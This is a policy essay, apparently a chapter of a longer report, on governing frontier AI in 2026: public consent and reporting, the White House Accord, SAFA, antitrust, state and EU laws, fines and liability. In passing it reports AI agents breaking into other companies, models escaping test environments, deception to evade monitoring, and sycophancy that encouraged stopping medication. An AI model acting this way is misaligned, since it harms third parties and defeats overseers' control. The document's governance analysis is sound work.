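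The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on assemblies and argues for paying attention to "enduring democratic publics", the lasting groups through which people form opinions and act together. Unions, churches and political parties still exist after an assembly has disbanded, including when a government breaks its promise. A permanent council can partly make up for assemblies being temporary. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has one made up of citizens chosen by lottery. It picks subjects for new assemblies and follows what the regional parliament does with the assemblies' advice. But Ostbelgien has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, and its parliament agreed to the arrangement.

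### Withdrawing consent after release

Even if an assembly met all these objections and approved a new generation of models, its approval would rest on what people knew then. Patients in a medical trial may leave at any time, partly because they learn more about the treatment as the trial goes on. People who accept an AI system will also learn more about it, and the company may change the system after they have agreed. On this argument, permission given once is not enough, and people also need ways to find out what has gone wrong since and to withdraw their permission.

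An episode from April 2025 illustrates both needs. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, users complained that it flattered them. The model also supported conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem in its own tests, and it reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI noticed the fault because so many users posted about it. The posts were often funny or alarming, so they spread. A fault that harmed only a few people, or made a dull story, might have gone on for months.

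Dai and colleagues propose a formal reporting system in its place, modeled partly on the one for vaccines in the United States. Patients and doctors use that system to report health problems after a vaccination. One report means little, because people fall ill for many reasons. Officials compare the number of reports with the number they would normally expect, and then investigate. This comparison drew attention to a link between COVID-19 vaccines and heart inflammation.

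The same arithmetic would work for a chatbot. Suppose people normally file 100 reports a month of dangerous medical advice, give or take 10 by chance. If the number rises to 160 after an update, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though no single report proves anything. Sorting the reports by type of user could also reveal a harm that doesn't show in the total. Dai and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan software that turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others.

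Dai and colleagues know of no system in mainstream use for AI that gathers people's reports about one product, looks for patterns and ties the findings to action. Existing tools do only part of this. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Anthropic's Clio groups Claude conversations by subject, which can reveal unexpected uses, but it doesn't collect reports of problems from users.

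Whether such a system amounted to more than customer feedback would depend on who ran it. If OpenAI collected the reports on ChatGPT, it would decide what counted as a problem and whether to reverse an update, so the public would stay on the same rung of Arnstein's ladder. A government agency with the power to suspend a product, as American regulators can already suspend a vaccine, could turn the reports into something like withdrawn consent.

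People can report harm only after it has happened, which is acceptable when a model gives bad advice but cannot prevent extinction. Reports also come from people who have used the product, whereas the agents behind the July break-in were still in testing, and their victims were other companies. No one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, because the copies stay on their computers. For such models, and for the gravest dangers, the public would need the power to refuse before release or before training.

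If permission to run or train a class of models expired after a year unless a legislature or assembly renewed it, developers would have to come back with evidence, and the public would not have to organize a campaign to stop them. But hospitals and businesses build their work around these systems and could not easily replace them if permission lapsed. Individual users may object as well. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of those who complained had grown attached to the model's warmth, which other people had reported as a fault.

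## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House Accord

A permission that expires is useful only if some authority is willing to refuse renewal. Between July and September 2026, employees and then chief executives of the frontier developers asked the American government to help them slow down. The accord they eventually signed with President Trump promises audits but leaves the pace of development to each company.

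### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, but it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. On June 4, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

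A GitHub user saved the first day's list, which had 1,134 names according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 533 were Anthropic employees, 330 worked at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so support was very uneven. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Despite this senior support, 267 people signed anonymously.

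Dean Ball, who had opposed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also signed. He was working at OpenAI by then. He may have found a request to develop tools for pacing easier to support than a worldwide prohibition, because it leaves open who would use the tools and when.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was closer to a position shared by staff and management than to a staff revolt. Signing it also committed no company to anything, since the letter says that no company can slow down alone. For the first charge, the letter is good evidence of what insiders believe about competition but weaker evidence of what their employers would give up.

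### From Amodei's call to Trump's threat

On September 12 Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, the heads of three other leading developers, publicly backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Russell had said earlier that the executives wanted to stop but could not do so alone.

According to Austin, Trump responded to talk of slowing down by warning that the companies would face the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried it. Antitrust law is the most obvious source of criminal power over such a plan, because executives can go to prison for some agreements between competitors.

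The letter had asked Washington to make it safer for each company to hold back. Trump's threat made it riskier, because a company that slowed down could now face prosecution as well as the customers and investors it might already lose. The threat also weakened the assurance that companies in a stag hunt need, since an executive who on September 12 had believed a rival's promise to slow down now had reason to wonder whether the rival would dare to keep it.

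### What the accord requires

Trump invited the executives to the White House on September 29, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

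In the accord and its title, "super intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. So the accord is not an agreement about machines that far outperform every human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

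The text fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which results are bad enough to stop work |
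| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How much power the team has over developers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess the controls | Whom to hire, and whether to publish the findings |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the reports and ensure that staff fix any problems | How long a repair may take |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that lawmakers might eventually make the four layers compulsory, and promised to implement them either way.

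Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Audit results can stay private. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

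The wording of the audit clause supports Wheeler. An outside evaluator must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Suppose a company sets an alarm to sound only after a model has attacked ten outside systems. An auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works as intended, even though the first nine attacks would not set it off. To catch that fault, the auditor would also have to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

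The promises could still prevent some accidents. The clause on hacking addresses failures that had already happened, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. A separate team and an outside evaluator might notice a disconnected alarm that busy developers had missed. But seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made a similar promise to the Biden administration in July 2023, when they said they would have their models tested inside and outside the company before release.

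### Whether the companies wanted a speed limit

The two sides described the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited the president (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

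The executives asked for restraint on September 12, and 17 days later they signed a document that did not mention it. But the president had threatened to prosecute them for slowing down, so their signatures are weak evidence that they had never wanted to. They are also little guide to what the executives would have accepted from a government that offered a common rule.

OpenAI's conduct that day is more informative because it was voluntary. Brockman signed for the company while Altman presented new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant, which Basu describes as part of a push for more persistent and independent AI. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay protects those decisions from some investor pressure, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private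 investors at the same time, so it had not reduced its need for growth.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also setting up their own organization, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Austin, it will coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, and the companies will pay for it. They say they modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

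FINRA also gets its money from its members, but the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join, and it lets FINRA fine or expel them. The SEC, a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Austin thinks FINRA works only because of this supervision, and no public agency supervises SAFA.

The difference would matter most when all the members wanted the same thing. If a test delayed every new model by a month, SAFA's members could shorten the delay to a day by convincing only each other, while FINRA would have to justify a similar change for brokerages to the SEC. A company that disliked a ruling might also leave SAFA, because no law requires an AI developer to belong.

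Self-regulation can work when an accident at one firm would hurt the whole industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to restrain a careless competitor. But the nuclear industry also had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and its companies mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from getting ahead of each other.

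SAFA could be useful even without legal powers. If OpenAI finds that its agents can escape a type of test environment, Google needs to know within hours, and a permanent office could pass on the warning faster than a newspaper. Common tests would also make it harder for a company to choose only the ones its models pass. Limiting the pace of development is much harder for such an organization, because the companies that fund it would lose money from a limit.

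### How competition law can enforce the race

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. The public usually benefits when rivals race to offer a better product, so a promise by all of them to release it later looks suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled and agreed not to do it again.

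On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Subscribers in such a case can argue that a slowdown would make them wait longer for a better model while paying the same price.

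Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because several executives can favor the same policy without promising each other anything. American courts also allow competitors to lobby jointly for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The July letter, which asks the government to act, therefore carries much less legal risk than a private promise between Altman and Amodei to skip a training run.

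If the companies did make such a promise, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not excuse itself by claiming that competition was unsafe. An AI company that cited the risk of extinction would be making a similar argument, though about a far more serious danger.

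A lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it is likely to fail, because the possible damages are so large. To use invented figures, suppose a court decided that an illegal slowdown had deprived 50 million subscribers of improvements worth $2 a month for six months. The damages would be $600 million, which antitrust law would triple to $1.8 billion. A company's lawyers would weigh that risk before letting its executives discuss a pause with a rival. The calculation leaves out any catastrophe that the pause might have prevented.

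The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies allowed to discuss safety in private might also discuss prices.

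Existing antitrust law already leaves some room for companies to cooperate. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting rather than condemning them automatically. He suggests that officials treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Limiting research could temporarily leave more computing power for paying customers, although they would wait longer for better models.

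Austin reads the accord's clause on regular meetings as "a soft antitrust waiver", because it gives the companies federal approval to set safety standards together. That approval does not cover an agreement to slow down, so the administration can allow the cooperation it likes and still enforce antitrust law against anything that delays development. A company remains free to pause by itself, but the letter's signatories say competition prevents this. If the companies paused together, they would risk prosecution. A law that bound all of them would avoid the problem, because they would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with each other.

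### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

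The wait would matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company completes a much stronger model every six months and cannot start work on the next one until the wait is over. Two or three extra months per model would slow the company by a quarter to a third. If AI did most of the research and cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would slow it by two thirds to three quarters. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But the rule would have its greatest effect in the case the July letter was about, where AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

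Evaluators may be able to find a model's ordinary faults in two or three months. It is less clear that they could find goals the model was hiding, and a fixed wait would end whether or not they had finished. The government's power to block training would then matter more than the length of the wait.

Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". If they compared each model only with the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Ten successive improvements of 10% would make a model about 2.6 times as strong. Comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the wait would prevent this.

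### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Established firms sometimes welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. A $50 million safety assessment would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third quarter's rate, but half the money of a startup that had raised $100 million.

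Anthropic could gain in other ways. It has more experience of safety testing than most competitors, so it might influence the standards and find them easier to meet. Developers that let anyone download their models could struggle with rules written for companies that run models on their own computers. These are good reasons for legislators to get their advice from people outside Anthropic.

The proposal doesn't fit the charge very well, though. It covers frontier developers, and a startup with $100 million has far too little money to train a frontier model. The waiting period would also hurt whichever company was ahead, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a rule, and even less likely to give officials the power to stop its own training runs.

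Sacks's two reactions are also hard to reconcile. He praised an accord that lets the companies choose their auditors and meet to write their own standards, then condemned a plan that would give the government power over the companies. The accord is closer than the plan to what people usually mean by regulatory capture. A law could still favor Anthropic, intentionally or not, but its text would be better evidence of that than Amodei's motives.

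### The argument about China

The main argument against slowing down, and a serious one, is that the United States would lose its lead to China. Chinese developers are only months behind, and an American law would not bind them. If the American lead were eight months and Chinese companies kept up their pace, three 90-day waits in a row would erase it. The strongest models would then belong to companies under an authoritarian government, which could use them for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons. The United States would also have less influence over any later international rules.

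But this is an argument against slowing down unilaterally, and the July letter asked for an international effort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "won't pause", but the administration can hardly know whether China would join such an effort without asking. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

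Supporters of rapid development can answer that China might sign an agreement and then cheat. Outsiders would find it hard to tell what a data center in another country was training, and a country that secretly broke the agreement would gain more if the other side had slowed down. This risk is a strong reason to demand inspections before relying on any agreement, but a weaker reason to avoid developing the tools for inspections. Developing those tools is close to what the letter's signatories wanted.

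A lead also gives a country time to wait. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use only part of the American lead, and the leading companies' unreleased models suggest that the lead is larger than their products indicate. The United States could do this once or twice, but a long series of waits would need either Chinese participation or some other way to keep the lead.

Moving faster doesn't secure the American lead if China can steal the resulting models. RAND found that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable government hackers, so if a company hurried to build a stronger model, China might get it too. Time spent on security could therefore do more for the American position than the same time spent on training. And Americans would gain little from being first if the developer lost control of its AI.

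Fear of a rival can also outlast the reason for it. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined that project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Unlike Germany in 1944, China is still competing, so the fear may be justified. But the comparison suggests that officials should regularly check how far ahead they are and what they would do differently if their lead grew.

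Amodei's support for a law that would bind only American developers suggests that Anthropic worries more about OpenAI and Google than about China, or that he thinks the American lead over China is long enough to outlast a delay. The administration seems to worry more about China. By September 2026, American developers were therefore under pressure from their government as well as from each other, and ending commercial competition alone might not have slowed them much.

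### Who took part

Nobody represented the public separately at the White House on September 29. Voters had never seen the accord, and Congress did not vote on it. A defender of the accord could say that Trump represented Americans because they had elected him, but his preference for speed conflicted with the caution that most Americans had expressed in polls that month. People in other countries could not vote for or against him.

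The accord is public, so people can read what the companies promised. They will find it much harder to learn whether the companies keep those promises, because the audits can remain private and the signatories' regular meetings have no public members. Austin argues that legitimate AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and objects to a few executives and officials making these decisions in closed meetings.

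Officials kept their own means of influence over the companies. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing ceremony and revealed the next morning that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Trump soon put him on a new "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The investigation could protect consumers, but an agency whose chairman also sits on the president's AI task force could use it to punish a company for slowing down. People outside the government would struggle to tell which was happening.

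Some people who want slower development have started to organize outside the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow down AI. Its supporters want much the same thing as the employees who signed the July letter. Unlike those employees, they cannot withhold models or take part in the companies' meetings, so they will have to work through elected politicians.

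## Laws and government powers over developers

Campaigners for slower development need politicians' support because only governments can restrict a developer without its consent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Most of these powers concern what developers disclose, test or release, and they do little to change how much a developer gains by getting ahead of its competitors.

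### What three of the laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same large developers | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, or designated by the European Commission |
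| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
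| Enforcement | In force since January 2026 | Begins in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers three kinds of contribution: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

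California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep that promise. It may also discourage precise promises, since a commitment to a specific test is easier to violate than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

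Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this approach as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad rules by legislating early and the risk of leaving people unprotected by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

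The EU sets more of the duties itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, EU rules mainly apply to models that companies offer in Europe. Most of them would not cover a dangerous model that a developer trained in California and used only for its own research.

Both laws rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that early reasoning models fell below some thresholds although they were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the companies instead, including their research practices and unreleased models. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by adding a revenue test and counting the computing power used in later training. A state department must also review its definitions every year.

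### The maximum fine beside a year's revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026. Beside that figure, the maximum fines look like this:

| Fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 3%) | 3% | 11 days |

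Relative to OpenAI's revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is equivalent to a one-dollar fine for a person who earns $50,000 a year. The state can fine a company for several violations, but 100 maximum fines would total only 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

If a risk assessment delayed a model by a week and the delay cost the company $100 million, skipping the assessment would save money in California even if the company were certain to pay the $1 million fine. A European fine of $1.5 billion would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about 7%. The $100 million figure is invented, but the real cost of delay would have to be less than $1 million for California's fine alone to deter the company. The law may still work through embarrassment, since a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could lose far more in sales than in fines if customers saw it breaking its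 own safety rules.

### An incident that the law did not cover

SB 53 was first seriously tested when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

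That leaves out many of the near misses that would be most useful to know about. Airlines and pilots report close calls as well as crashes, because a close call can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which SB 53 does not.

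California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws instead. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control, the two would owe about $400,000 in total. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, and in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people misled. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million people, the maximum under the older consumer law would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, far more than a developer could owe under the state's new AI law.

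The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the allegedly unlawful practices. That would weaken the growth incentive more directly than a fixed fine, because a company could not keep what it gained from such practices. But OpenAI loses money, so it is hard to know what profits a court would find. It may instead have gained market share or a better model, neither of which it could easily hand over.

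According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. If that is right, officials with a subpoena have already learned of about three times as many incidents as the company chose to publish.

### Federal control over releases

The federal government has no comparable statute on frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

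On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Developers that saw a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably feel obliged to comply with future requests.

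This power affects growth much more than SB 53 does, because a company cannot sell a model that the government has taken off the market. A company that expects such an order also has a reason to fix problems before release. But export controls do not stop the company from using the model internally to build its next one, unless officials extend them to internal use.

An ordinary license has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. When an American drug company applies to sell a medicine, it knows what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal in court. Developers and the public know much less about the AI framework. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

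Secrecy makes it hard to tell why officials act. They may have had good evidence that Anthropic's models were dangerous, and publishing that evidence could have helped attackers. But the administration had also quarreled with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Trump later threatened to prosecute companies for slowing down, so his administration has both held back releases and opposed a slowdown. A future official could use these powers to protect the public, to punish a critic or to favor a competitor.

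### The attempt to override state laws

Some Republicans and technology companies want one national policy instead of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

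The case for a national law is reasonable. A company trains one model for the whole country, and 50 sets of testing rules could consume staff time without making anyone safer. Voters in Texas also have no say over a California law that affects the products they use. But the case depends on how strong the federal law is, because a weak one would block stronger state laws during three years in which AI may change enormously.

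California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot pass its own rules on how they manage that risk, though it can restrict their buildings.

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have spent heavily to influence politicians. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

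The $125 million is less than OpenAI takes in on an average day, although it came from individuals and investors, not from OpenAI. Someone with a large stake in a frontier developer could lose far more from a strict law than it costs to campaign against one. Anthropic's donation shows that a developer may also spend money to support rules, although the suspicion of regulatory capture applies here too. Either way, people with a financial interest in AI are funding much of the debate over who should control it.

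### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Even without a law about AI, American courts can make a developer pay the people it injures by failing to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio. Few tugboats carried one then, but the court still found the owners at fault because a radio cost far less than the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could be at fault for skipping a cheap safety test, even if all its rivals skipped it too.

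If liability made a developer pay for all the damage it caused, the developer would, in principle, count the public's losses as its own. This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a delay that costs it $10 billion would reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would do $5 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected loss of $50 billion (1% of $5 trillion). But the company can lose only the $500 billion it has, so the delay saves it an expected $5 billion. That is less than the delay costs, so the company goes ahead without it. A disaster ten times as large would not change its decision, because the company still could not lose more than $500 billion.

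A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. But Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nuclear industry has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' liability to the insurance available to the industry, now roughly $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that the act guarantees quick compensation but does not limit the damage itself.

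Removing the limit on liability would not give a company the money to pay for a disaster. Japan's nuclear operators have unlimited liability, but the Fukushima plant's operator could not pay for the 2011 disaster, and the government took control of the company the next year.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages for small accidents that could have been much worse. If about 100 small accidents happen for every $5 trillion disaster, a court could add $50 billion to the damages for each small accident. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money. But nobody knows how many small accidents happen for each disaster, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Under that limit, a court could usually add no more than $90 million for an accident that did $10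 million of harm.

Ball would reduce liability instead. In his proposal, developers could volunteer for inspection by government-authorized private bodies, and certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection might persuade companies to accept stricter standards than a legislature could write, but they would also lose one reason to prevent misuse that the inspectors had not thought of. Competing inspectors might attract clients by being lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this. Under nuclear law, by contrast, operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that other people cause, according to Kierans and colleagues.

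### Licenses, limits on research and a cap on risk

The available instruments change different parts of a developer's decision:

| Instrument | Example | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53 | What officials and the public know | The developer can reveal a danger and still accept it |
| Liability | California's lawsuit | What the developer pays after harm | It cannot pay more than it has |
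| Licensing | Federal release controls, in practice | Whether it may sell or use a model | Officials may judge badly or abuse the power |
| Limit on computing power | California's proposed SB 27 | How fast it can do research | Better methods achieve more with the same computers |
| Cap on risk | Safety goals for nuclear reactors | How much danger it may create | Nobody can yet measure AI's risk reliably |

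In December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond requiring disclosure. Under one of them, AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to oversee large developers, who would no longer choose their own. The Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, internal use or release. The bill would cover research that export controls might miss.

SB 27 addresses the pace of development directly. Developers would have to report each month how they divided their computing power among research, safety and customers. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research and require a minimum share for safety. The limit and the minimum work best together because, in Gan's model, firms that had to spend more on safety responded by racing harder, and a limit on research would prevent that.

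White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker, blames a "race dynamic" for AI development outpacing safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". If competition is the reason, limiting all developers' research should help more than further promises from individual companies.

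A research limit would be hard to enforce, however. When a model writes code for the company that built it, the company might record the work as customer service, and officials would have to show that it was research. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, so the state would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the pace steady. A company could also move research to another state. The California bills would not take effect until January 2028 unless the legislature passes them as urgent measures, which takes a two-thirds vote. Thomas Woodside, whose organization sponsors both bills, thinks AI could begin fully improving itself in 2027.

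A cap on risk would limit the danger directly. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in any kind of accident, or about one chance in two million a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, which is 20,000 times as high. If a regulator applied the nuclear goal to AI and accepted his estimate, no frontier developer could continue.

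Reactor engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown from estimates of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a similar method for a model that might hide its goals. A cap on risk would therefore have to place the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström proposes, or rely on a substitute such as a limit on computing power.

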